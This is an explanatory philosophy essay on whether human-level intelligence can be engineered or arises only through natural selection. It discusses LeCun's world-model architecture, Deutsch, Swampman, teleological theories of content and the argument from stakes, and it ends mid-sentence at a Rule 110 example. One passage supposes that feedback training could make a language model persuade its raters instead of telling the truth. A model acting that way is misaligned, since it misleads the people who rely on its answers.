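# Can intelligence be built, or only selected?

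## What the two sides claim

Two camps in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether people can build a machine as intelligent as a human being. On the engineering view, they can, by designing, combining, training and enlarging computational systems. Present machines then differ from people only in degree, and enough small improvements would close the gap. On the selection view, nobody can build intelligence, because it arises only through selection, the process in which living things vary and the better-suited ones survive and breed. In the strictest version, only organisms with something to lose can be intelligent. Machines then differ from people in kind, and giving them more of what they already have would not close the gap.

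In 2022, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, published one of the engineering side's most explicit plans for building intelligence. He describes a machine part by part, which makes the plan a natural target for anyone who thinks intelligence can't be assembled from parts. Much of the dispute is about how natural selection differs from the way engineers train a network.

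### Selection and training

Natural selection works on populations. Organisms differ a little, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and those whose differences help them survive and breed leave more descendants. For example, in a population of small animals, some freeze when a shadow passes overhead and some do not. Hawks catch fewer of the ones that freeze, their offspring tend to freeze too, and after enough generations nearly the whole population does it. This happens without anyone setting a target or any single animal having to learn. Computer scientists can run a similar procedure on programs by copying a program with small random changes, keeping the copies that do best at some task, and repeating.

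Training usually works on a single neural network. Such a network consists of simple arithmetic units in layers, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does with an input, and training adjusts them. An engineer chooses a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. A computer then works out how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly (these slopes together make up the gradient) and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

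new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input x by w, and the right answer for x = 2 is 6. With w = 2, the output is 4 and the squared error is 4. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so a step size of 0.05 moves w to 2.4. The output becomes 4.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training a large model repeats this process with billions of weights.

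Training methods differ in where the right answers come from. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) describe three methods. In supervised learning, people label each example with the answer. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions and receives rewards. In self-supervised learning, the training procedure hides part of the data and the network predicts the hidden part. They estimate that a sample provides millions of bits of information in self-supervised learning, 10 to 10,000 bits in supervised learning, and only a few bits, for some samples, in reinforcement learning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word in text, which is a form of self-supervised learning.

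In training, then, an engineer decides what counts as doing better. In nature nobody does. An animal leaves descendants or it doesn't.

### The argument that only selection will do

The strict selection view defines intelligence as the accuracy with which a system keeps adapting to an uncertain world in which it bears the consequences of its mistakes. A bacterium that copes well with its surroundings is therefore intelligent with respect to them, and a clever species that wrecks the conditions for its own survival is less intelligent than its members believe. The view treats reasoning, language, planning and mathematics as tools that some intelligent creatures developed late, not as intelligence itself.

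One argument for the definition is historical. For about four billion years, conditions on Earth kept changing. Some organisms failed to adapt and died out, and the survivors are the ancestors of everything now alive. No one designed them or trained them on a dataset. This selection led to minds, then abstract thought, then mathematics, and very recently computers, with each stage depending on the one before. According to this argument, a computer can therefore describe the process that led to it but cannot be an instance of that process.

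Defenders of the view then contrast a wound with a loss value. A wound changes an animal's body, and the changed body behaves differently afterwards. A loss value is a number that a training program computes from outside and uses to adjust the weights. Fear, likewise, arose because incautious ancestors died young, not because any ancestor calculated that caution was useful. Extra cameras, touch sensors and feedback do not help a machine, they argue, because it still has nothing at stake.

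The remaining premise is that nobody could have listed the dangers that shaped animals or known their odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes because nobody knows in advance what the possible outcomes are. If nobody can quantify the pressures that produced minds, nobody can simulate them either. So a fly is more intelligent than any machine can ever be, however many tasks the machine does better, and adding modules to the machine brings it no closer to the fly.

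Several of these steps are weaker than they look. Coming last does not limit what computers can do. Friedrich Wöhler made urea in a laboratory in 1828, though chemists had previously found it only in the products of living bodies. The contrast between the wound and the loss value is also overstated, because a weight update changes the network and how it later behaves. The two still differ in that an engineer chose the loss and a bad score does not kill the network.

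Uncertainty can be quantified without predicting the future. A casino can calculate exact odds on a roulette wheel without knowing where the ball will land. Defenders of the argument are therefore mistaken when they claim that anyone who could quantify uncertainty could predict the future perfectly. A better, narrower version of the worry is that a system trained on a fixed set of situations may be unable to handle a situation outside it. Joel Lehman and colleagues raise this objection to current machine learning without concluding that machines can never be intelligent.

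Accuracy of adaptation, one part of the definition, is a matter of degree. A robot that found its own power, repaired itself and avoided harm would seem to have some of it, and a better robot would have more, so a robot would differ from a fly only in degree. Only the definition's further condition, that the consequences must fall on a living body, makes the difference one of kind. The history of life does not establish that condition. It shows how intelligence did arise, but a separate argument is needed to show that it could arise in no other way.

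### LeCun's plan

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) compares how quickly people and machines learn to drive. An adolescent learns in about 20 hours of practice. Self-driving systems were still far from human reliability in 2022, despite enormous amounts of data from human experts and millions of trials in virtual environments. LeCun's explanation is that people already have a world model when they start driving, an ability to predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to their own actions. A learner who has never skidded can foresee that taking a bend too fast will end badly, while a system that learns from rewards alone may need thousands of trials to learn this.

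The machine that he proposes has six modules:

- The perception module takes signals from sensors and estimates the current state of the world, extracting what is relevant to the task.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts what may happen next, either in the natural course of things or as the result of actions under consideration. It has to allow for several possible futures.
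- The cost module computes a single number, the "energy", for how badly off the machine is. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, stands for pain, hunger and other basic drives; engineers wire it in and training never changes it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future states.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs, and the critic learns from this store.
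- The actor proposes sequences of actions, looks for the one with the lowest expected cost and sends its first action to the motors.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand and is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals.

In operation, perception supplies an estimate of the present state, s₀. The actor proposes actions a₀, a₁ and so on. The world model predicts s₁ from s₀ and a₀, then s₂ from s₁ and a₁, up to some horizon T, and the cost module adds up the energy of the predicted states:

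total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where C(s) = intrinsic cost of s + critic's estimate for s

The actor changes the proposed actions to lower the total cost, carries out the first one, and the cycle repeats. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in the module's output would change the cost. Gradient descent, the method that trains a network, can then also improve a plan. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. Dawid and LeCun note that the key difference is that this machine learns its model instead of receiving it from an engineer.

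It would learn largely by watching. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, so the world model predicts a simplified description of the scene. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary from LeCun's employer at the time, gives the example of a driver who must anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on roadside trees.

The intrinsic cost is the part of LeCun's design that comes closest to what the selection view requires. He wants behaviour to come from objectives inside the machine rather than from rewards a trainer hands out, and he expects such machines to have the equivalent of emotions. Meta AI lists damage to the agent among the things the intrinsic cost should register. A robot built this way would have a number that rises when something harms it, and it would predict the rise and act to avoid it. A defender of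 the selection view can reply that an engineer still wrote the list of what counts as harm, whereas no one wrote one for animals. That is true, but it is less clear why it should matter once the machine works. The answer depends on whether having goals requires a history of selection.

The plan leaves some parts unspecified. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" module and does not explain how it would find subgoals. Meta AI said that how to train the critic and use the memory were among the unsolved problems, and it did not guarantee success. Engineers have since built models based on some of the plan's ideas.

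LeCun also denies that making present systems larger would be enough. Language models work on tokens, which are items from a finite list, such as words. This suits text, because a model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. In 2022 he also considered language models capable of only very limited reasoning, because they did not search for actions that would reach a goal. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he accepts that some systems now have a language model generate many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, though he considers this a very primitive kind of search.

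LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and raised $1.03 billion for a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models are getting really good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported in July that he still considers language models a dead end. Yet he told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day match humans in every domain, after a few conceptual breakthroughs.

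The engineering view therefore doesn't depend on the belief that scaling is enough. If language models stall short of human level, LeCun will have been right about them, but that won't weaken the engineering view, whereas if they reach it, he will have been wrong about them and the engineering view will have been proved right.

### Degree or kind, built or selected

The strict selection view combines two claims, that minds differ in kind from machines and that only selection can produce a mind. Neither claim implies the other, and all four combinations of accepting or rejecting them have defenders.

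LeCun belongs under "degree" and "built". He compares cats, people and future machines by the same abilities, chiefly prediction and planning, and expects better designs to give machines more of them. However, he also thinks that enlarging a language model would never turn it into a mind, which sounds like a difference of kind. He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised, a set of abilities that evolved because they were useful for survival. This agrees with the selection view about the past, but he doesn't conclude from it that intelligence can't be built.

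Jeff Clune, also a computer scientist, proposes using computer search processes, including evolution-like ones, to discover an intelligent system, which he thinks may be quicker than designing one by hand. His approach makes selection central but still allows for machines with minds. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, argues by contrast that minds differ in kind from today's machines, but that people can still build one.

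| | People can build it | It comes from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of degree | LeCun | Clune, with the selection running in computers |
| Difference of kind | Deutsch | The strict selection view, with selection only among living things |

Deutsch argues in *Creative Blocks*, an essay that appears in abridged form on the Oxford Martin School's site (2012), that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible and that six decades of research had made no progress towards it. By AGI he means a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people.

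Deutsch derives the possibility of building intelligence from the universality of computation. According to this principle, a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate everything that the laws of physics require a physical object to do, in as fine detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program does what a brain does. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about Deutsch's essay, argues more briefly that since brains produce intelligence, it seems natural that a machine could too. Deutsch's longer argument also identifies the kind of machine, since it implies that an ordinary computer is enough if someone finds the program.

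That program would differ in kind because it would have to create new explanations, as people do when they work out why apples fall or why there are infinitely many prime numbers. Deutsch thinks that nothing else on Earth does this. He says apes pick up useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. He adds that nobody can specify this ability in the way that programmers specify everything else, in a line from the full essay that a reader copied into *Creative blocks*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. A programmer can check a chess program against the rules of chess, but cannot write down in advance an explanation that no one has thought of.

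Deutsch therefore thinks that better game players and chatbots bring AGI no nearer. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he discussed this point in a talk at Cambridge, along with the claim that AGI is inevitable but very hard. He thinks researchers are missing a philosophical theory of how people arrive at explanations, and he looks for it in the work of Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. Once they have that theory, he argues, the rest "cannot be all that difficult", because humans can arrive at explanations and chimpanzees can't, so the information behind this ability must fit into the relatively few differences between their DNA and ours.

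That inference proves less than Deutsch wants, because the differences between humans and other apes are changes to an ape brain that already sees, remembers and learns. A short list of changes to a long program is little use without the program itself. Universality guarantees that a suitable program exists but provides no method for finding it.

A defender of the selection view will object that a perfect simulation of a heart pumps no blood, so a perfect simulation of a brain need not think. Whether this objection holds depends on what intelligence is. If it is producing explanations, it is like arithmetic, because an explanation from a simulated brain would be as good as any other, just as a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. If it is staying alive, it is like pumping blood. Deutsch and defenders of the strict selection view both believe in a difference of kind, but they disagree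 about what that difference is.

The two sides are closer on whether thinking itself involves selection. Popper described learning as trial and the elimination of error, which looks much like selection among ideas. In the LessWrong thread *Creative blocks*, a participant replied to Deutsch that creativity must be a form of search and that the field needs better search and learning algorithms. LeCun also thinks that search among possible solutions is essential. So a machine designed entirely by people might still think by producing many candidates and discarding most of them. This isn't selection among living things, so it doesn't support the strict view, but it does support a looser one, that intelligence needs something like selection somewhere.

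### Three readings of "cannot be built"

The phrase "cannot be built" may express a definition: nothing people build counts as intelligent, no matter what it does. Experiments cannot test this definition, because no performance would count against it. People can still challenge it by asking whether it fits the cases they are sure of and what it implies for odd ones, such as an exact copy of a human brain that somebody assembled last week. An engineer could also accept the definition and lose nothing, because new medicines designed by a machine would work just as well if the machine did not count as intelligent.

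The claim that building intelligence is impossible in principle means that no method of design could produce a machine with human abilities. A single success would refute it. Deutsch argues that the right program exists, which falls short of a success, and his argument leaves open that the only such program might be a copy of a brain that evolution made. Failed attempts are weak evidence for the claim, since the next attempt may work. A demonstration that designers need something they cannot get would support it. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger comes close to this when he argues that nobody can work out a finished brain from its genome without running the process of growth.

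The obstacle may instead be practical: a design is possible, but finding it would take more computing, time or knowledge than we have. The evidence on this is mostly numerical and can change within a year. It includes estimates of how many creatures over how many generations evolution needed, how much of that search engineers could skip, and how far engineered systems have come for the money spent. Evolution's four billion years may overstate the difficulty, because most of them passed before any animal had a nervous system, and an engineer who can measure a system's error and calculate which changes reduce it may need far fewer trials than blind variation does.

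The argument for the strict selection view uses all three readings without distinguishing them. The claim that a fly outranks every possible machine, however well the machine performs, can only be true by definition. The premise about unquantifiable uncertainty is meant to show that building intelligence is impossible in principle. The claim that no dataset can replay four billion years of adaptation works best as a point about practice, and even then it assumes that a builder would have to replay them. Someone could accept the full definition and still have no reason to doubt that LeCun's machine, if anyone finishes it, will learn to drive in 20 hours.

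## Whether being intelligent requires a history of selection

The claim that nothing people build counts as intelligent, whatever it can do, makes intelligence depend on a thing's history. Similar views are common in the philosophy of biology, where many philosophers think that an organ's history determines what the organ is for, and some of them say the same about thoughts.

### What a heart is for

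A heart pumps blood, and it also thumps. Doctors find the thumping useful, but nobody thinks hearts are for thumping. The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the difference lies in why hearts are there. In his formula, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump.

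Two other philosophers, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, tied this idea to natural selection. On their theory, a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that led selection to favour them. Hearts have the function of pumping because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, who inherited such hearts. The theory explains how an organ can fail. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because that function comes from what the hearts of the animal's ancestors did.

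Thoughts can fail too, by being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the puzzle of why a thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and not about sunshine or nothing at all. According to teleological theories, what a thought is about depends at least partly on functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) illustrates this with frogs. Suppose a certain brain activity helped ancestral frogs to breed because it carried information about flies. The same activity in a living frog then has the function of carrying information about flies, and so it represents flies. If the frog snaps at a drifting seed, its brain has misrepresented the seed as a fly, a failure of function much like the diseased heart's.

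According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection is that such functions are indeterminate. The activity that helped ancestral frogs catch flies also tracked small dark moving specks, and selection would have favoured it under either description. If the activity represents specks, a frog that snaps at a seed makes no mistake. Defenders of the theory disagree about how to answer this objection, and the same difficulty arises when the theory is applied to chatbots.

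The theory is about what thoughts refer to, and it has consequences for intelligence only with the further premise that an intelligent thing must have states that are about something. With that premise, anything without the right sort of history would lack intelligence, however cleverly it behaved.

### Davidson's Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a being with no history of selection. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends, moves into his house and goes on writing what look like philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson thought that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that the sounds he makes mean nothing.

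Millikan had imagined a similar double in 1984 and had also denied it any beliefs, hopes or fears. Her main reason was that it has no ancestors, while Davidson's was that it has no personal past. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) considers the suspicion that the dispute is only about the word "thinking". If Swampman has everything that usually goes with thinking except the history, perhaps we can apply the word to what he does or not, as we please.

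She replies that a science can study human beings as a group because of their history. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs copy their genes from earlier frogs and selection keeps weeding out harmful changes. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson because the two have the same molecules in the same places. Davidson therefore belongs to one group with the rest of humanity and another with Swampman. But no group that supports inferences from one member to the others contains both Swampman and the rest of humanity, so the fact that people salivate when they smell food doesn't explain why Swampman would.

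Millikan also argues that what Swampman would do in various situations can't determine what his thoughts are about. Suppose he sees his wife's sister Elise in the garden and behaves as though she were his wife. To call this a mistake, we need grounds for saying that his thought was about the wife alone, rather than about the wife or Elise. We could look at how he would react in other circumstances, but we would have to decide which ones count. He would also respond to a lookalike in Australia, if someone brought her over, and at a magicians' convention almost anything might fool him. Millikan thinks an ordinary person's history picks out the relevant circumstances, but Swampman has no history.

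This view has consequences that are hard to accept. Millikan says that none of Swampman's organs works properly or improperly, and that if his brain makes good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking. She concludes that he "thinks not at all". So if his heart stopped, a surgeon who restarted it would not be correcting a fault. If he produced a new proof, it would be a good proof even though nobody had thought of it. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, in which this problem was their main reason for not accepting such theories.

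A compromise in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* requires only that a structure still be present for a reason that gives it a function. That wording seems to include the heart of a Swampman who has been alive for a week, since it is still there partly because it has been pumping. But if a week is enough, a week of some other process might be too, and the argument no longer depends on four billion years of evolution.

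### Whether training confers functions

Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a past. Training changed its weights because some of its outputs were better than others, so its parts are as they are because of what they did. This looks much like Wright's formula.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) build a detailed argument on the resemblance. They begin with an old puzzle about a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries and never to a thing in the world. A language model that has seen only text seems to be in the same position, whereas human thoughts are somehow about things in the world. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most philosophers agree on roughly two conditions for an internal state to be about a thing. The state must carry information about the thing, and a history of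 selection or learning must have given the state a function that involves the thing.

They argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model trained on what people write is connected to uranium in the same way, through the people who wrote about it.

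The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a function that concerns only text. A model that continues a false sentence with the most likely word has performed that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the model the function of producing true statements. In this stage, people rank several answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the language model's weights are changed so that its answers score well with that network. The people are usually told to consider truthfulness when ranking, so how well an answer matches the world affects the model's final weights. When the model then produces a false statement, it fails at its function, as the frog's brain does with the seed.

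The frog's problem also applies to models trained on human rankings. People who rank answers reward what seems true to them, and a convincing falsehood can score as well as a fact. The training might give a model the function of being truthful or the function of persuading the people who rank it, just as selection might have given the frog a fly detector or a speck detector. Even so, a theory built for hearts and frogs doesn't rule out machines. Anyone who uses selected functions to defend the strict view has to explain why learning inside a computer is the wrong sort of history. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that on some leading theories learning is enough without selection, and add that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

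They claim only that a language model's internal states can be about the world, not that the model understands anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the right question but denies that they have answered it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that any reference a language model achieves is derivative, because it comes from what people do in the world and have left behind in their language.

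*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* ("etiological" means "from causal history") rejects the appeal to training. On its account, an AI system's function comes from what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only next-word prediction. The function of each of its parts is whatever that part does to contribute, whether or not anyone knows about it. For example, Roman builders made concrete that resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that stop cracks. Stopping cracks was the minerals' function in Roman harbours, even though the builders didn't know about it.

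If that is right, engineers can't appeal to training to show that a machine has purposes independent of people. But history wouldn't matter either, because a network whose weights someone hit on by luck would have the same functions as a trained one once people used it for the same job. A language model would be like a tool whose meaning comes from people, which is what defenders of the argument from stakes say about all machines.

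### Definitions by ability

Computer scientists mostly define intelligence without mentioning the past. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, quote the best-known version, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also gave it as a formula:

intelligence of agent π = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

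V is the total reward an agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simple environments count for more. With just two environments, whose shortest programs are 2 and 4 bits long, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16. An agent that scores 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second gets 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225. An agent that scores 0.6 and 1.0 gets 0.15 + 0.0625 = 0.2125, slightly less despite its perfect score in the second. No general method exists for calculating K, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be run as a test.

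The formula does not refer to where the agent came from, so Swampman gets the same score that Davidson would have got, and so does a machine that behaves as Davidson would.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests for AI systems, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, since a programmer can produce skill at any one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account how much the system already knew and how much experience it needed, so the past matters a little. Swampman would get no credit for his French, which he had from the start, but he could get as much as anyone for learning a new card game. The score doesn't depend on whether the built-in knowledge came from evolution, a programmer or a bolt of lightning.

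Weinbaum and Veitas criticize Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence for assuming an agent that is already separate from its surroundings and already has goals. The definition therefore covers how an agent solves problems but not how it comes to have them. They add that agents don't appear ready-made, and that some evolutionary process must have come earlier. This is a fair criticism of the definition as an account of how minds arise, but a weaker one of it as a measure, because we can measure an ability without explaining how it arose.

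### A conclusion that follows from the definition

The strict selection view defines a system as intelligent only so far as it keeps adapting to a world that can harm it. This definition comes from *what intelligence actually is*, an essay by the Substack writer athinkerinnature. The claim that machines can't be intelligent follows from the definition alone, so it doesn't predict that a machine will fail at any particular task. The writer grants that AI systems are clearly becoming more capable and useful, and someone who accepts the definition could still expect one of them to run a farm, teach a class and prove new theorems.

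The definition is hard to apply even to people. In the essay, a vaccine doesn't count as an adaptive success merely because it saves lives, since the larger population that results may damage the conditions on which everyone depends. It can be judged only by all of its consequences. But that means no one can yet tell whether vaccines were an intelligent invention or how intelligent their inventors were, so the definition no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by "intelligent."

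The essay uses a diagram of a heartbeat, which can't pump blood, to make the familiar point that simulating a heart is different from having one. But an artificial heart can pump blood, even though it doesn't belong to any line of living things. The two sides disagree about whether a thinking machine would be more like the diagram or the artificial heart, and the essay's comparison assumes an answer.

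I think the best defence of defining intelligence by its history comes from Millikan's point about groups that support inferences. Zoologists class bats with whales rather than with birds, even though bats fly, and this correctly leads them to expect milk and warm blood. Intelligence may be similar. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly also cross a road, notice that a client is upset and get out of a burning building, because people share a nature that selection gave them. We have no such grounds for expecting these abilities in a program that passes the same exam. If we call both intelligent, we are liable to expect them of the program anyway, though only the history people share supports that expectation.

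This is a good reason to be careful with test scores, but it doesn't show that machines can't be intelligent. We can put the program in a robot and test whether it can also cross a road. If it can, a history of selection is useful evidence of the ability but not a requirement for it.

### Humans on a scale of persistence

Measuring intelligence by survival would also rank humans below much older forms of life. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doesn't define intelligence as survival, but he asks how well general intelligence has helped those who have it survive, and his answer is unfavorable. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million, roughly 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria around three billion. When an asteroid wiped out about 76% of all species 66 million years ago, small animals with broad diets did best. The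 mammals among them had modest brains, which grew larger only afterwards.

Klotz cites evidence that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates, but that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because large brains mean longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. So a trait can help the individual and endanger the species. He adds that only humans have developed the means to destroy themselves, mostly within the last century.

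Some of these comparisons are uneven. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, and cyanobacteria are a far larger one, so it would be fairer to compare them with mammals or vertebrates than with humans alone. Every living thing also descends in an unbroken line from the origin of life, so by the crudest measure of persistence, everything alive is equally successful. Klotz himself warns of survivorship bias, since we see only the lineages that haven't yet died out, and says that 300,000 years is too short to judge by.

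If intelligence is persistence, as the strict selection view holds, then horseshoe crabs may well be more intelligent than people, and building a machine with "human-level intelligence" would be a puzzling goal. Defenders of the view can accept this, since they already judge a clever species by whether it preserves the conditions for its own survival. But then they are using "intelligence" to mean robustness, which nobody set out to measure, and their argument does not refute the engineers' claim that they can match human abilities.

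### The argument from stakes

A more demanding argument concerns what an organism is doing now. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, starts from the fact that an organism acts on its own behalf. It uses energy that it gathers itself, and its purposes mostly concern its own welfare or that of its kind. Bruiger calls such a system autopoietic, a term from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, meaning that its chief product is itself. A cell makes the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane keeps in the chemistry that makes more membrane. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself.

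Some events are good or bad for an organism because it can fall apart. Bruiger thinks value comes from this, and that without it a reward is just a signal. A trainer can reward a dog with a biscuit because the dog already wants to eat. Bruiger argues that reaching a goal makes no difference to a program, so the goal and the intelligence really belong to the programmer.

Varela and others developed this thought into the enactive approach to the mind. In one of Varela's examples, a bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar, which is food only because the bacterium's metabolism makes it so. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production can't explain how one living state is better for a cell than another, because it is all or nothing, and a cell either keeps itself going or dies. He therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity.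 The system must also register that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to reverse the drift. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argue that only such a system can tell what is relevant in a situation that nobody foresaw.

This argument offers more than the bare definition because it identifies a present difference between a bacterium and a chess program. But Swampman also meets its requirement, which its supporters on the selection side may not welcome. He has a metabolism and will die if he doesn't eat, even though he has no ancestors. He therefore has many purposes on the enactive account, though he has none on the theory of selected functions. The view that intelligence needs something at stake is separate from the view that it needs a history, and does not support it.

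If intelligence depends on having a stake in one's own survival, someone might build a machine that has one. Bruiger doubts that this would be easy, because robots don't make their own parts, and motors and circuit boards don't repair and maintain themselves as an animal's cells do. Animal bodies evolved through generations of deaths, and an equivalent process for robots would destroy a great many of them. He suggests that some form of selection may be the only way to produce such a machine. He allows that building one may be possible, but advises against trying because it would pursue its own interests instead of ours.

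Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, makes a similar argument, but one that engineers could answer. On this view, a species' survival needs shape its intelligence and are also the proper measure of it. Evolution doesn't shape artificial systems, so their builders have to supply an equivalent, either by describing it explicitly or by replicating it. Deery maintains that it is unclear how to do either, so we can't currently build machines that are intelligent in the way animals are. This is much weaker than the strict view because it is only about what we can build now. LeCun's intrinsic cost, with its built-in numbers for damage and hunger, is an attempt at the explicit description. Deery could reply that a short list of costs is a poor substitute for everything that shaped an animal's needs. That may be true, but engineers could add to the list.

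The claim that a tool has only its maker's intelligence is the least convincing part of the argument. Chess programs beat the people who wrote them. The goal of winning may belong to the programmers, since they chose it, but the ability to find the winning move can't, because they don't have it. A goal that comes from outside can also become one's own. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep for the shepherds' benefit, and nobody concludes that a collie's skill belongs to the shepherd. Bruiger can rightly reply that the collie was already an animal with needs, but this again makes the argument depend on being alive rather than on who did the selecting.

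### Organisms and machines on one scale

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, denies that there is a sharp line between organisms and machines for the argument to rely on. In a framework published in 2022, he ranks systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. A mechanical clock has to have its parts altered, while a thermostat only needs a new setting. A dog will respond to rewards, and a person may respond to a reason. Levin treats these as points on a continuum, and he wants to use experiments to place each system on it, without deciding in advance based on what the system is made of or how it arose.

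Levin's own laboratory has helped produce some awkward cases. In 2020, Levin and colleagues reported that they had made small moving bodies, called xenobots, from the skin and heart muscle cells of frog embryos. They used an evolution-like computer search to find shapes that should move well, then assembled the cells by hand. Later versions swim and can close up after a cut. In 2021, the group reported that some xenobots could push loose cells together into new xenobots. The first xenobots were alive and could repair themselves, but they had no xenobot ancestors, so natural selection had never favoured their body for anything.

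A difference of kind can exist along a continuum, as when water warms by degrees and then boils. But someone who insists on such a difference needs to say where the change happens. Bruiger accepts that autonomy appears to come in degrees, but says only that a real agent and a mere tool are categorically different. A defender of the strict view has a better answer to the xenobots, which is that every one of their cells descends from four billion years of survivors. On this view, people only arranged the cells in a new way, using living material that evolution had produced.

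If intelligence requires a history of selection, it is unclear what to say about someone whose brain is partly evolved and partly manufactured. Some patients already have electrodes in their brains, and a future engineer might replace more of the tissue with devices that do the same work. If the person stays intelligent until the last evolved cell is gone, then a single cell makes the difference between being intelligent and not, which seems implausible. If their intelligence instead fades as the proportion of evolved tissue falls, even though they talk and plan exactly as before, then intelligence is a matter of degree even on the strict view.

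## Arguments from what cannot be foreseen

Someone who rejects every definition that ties intelligence to a history of selection can still doubt that people could build an intelligent machine, because the builder might need to know things that nobody can know in advance. Natural selection doesn't need this knowledge, since whatever happens to work survives. If design does need it, no amount of better engineering will remove the obstacle.

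### From genome to brain

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger, in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), argues that a genome contains instructions for growing a brain, not a plan of the finished one. At each stage of growth, cells read some of their genes and make proteins, and some of those proteins determine which genes the cells read next. Most of the detail in a brain's wiring arises during this growth, and it is far more than the genome has room to store.

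Hiesinger gives the example of an apple seed in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*. We know the seed will become an apple tree because we have seen other apple seeds do so. Hiesinger thinks someone who had the seed's complete DNA sequence, but didn't know how similar sequences had turned out, could not work out what would grow from it. He admits that some geneticists are more optimistic.

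Small changes can also have effects that nobody would guess. Suppose a mutation makes a common enzyme 5% more active. The heart and kidneys work as before, but one type of neuron now has less time to form connections, so the adult brain is wired slightly differently.

If nobody can calculate a brain from a genome, nobody can work backwards from the brain they want to a genome that would produce it. Anyone who wants that brain can only change genes at random, grow the brain, see how well it works and keep the changes that helped. This is evolution, and Hiesinger says in the interview that nothing else can program something like our brain.

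### Rule 110

Hiesinger supports the claim about prediction with an example from mathematics. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), with a rule for producing the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its present colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so the whole rule fits in a table with eight entries. This is the table for Rule 110:

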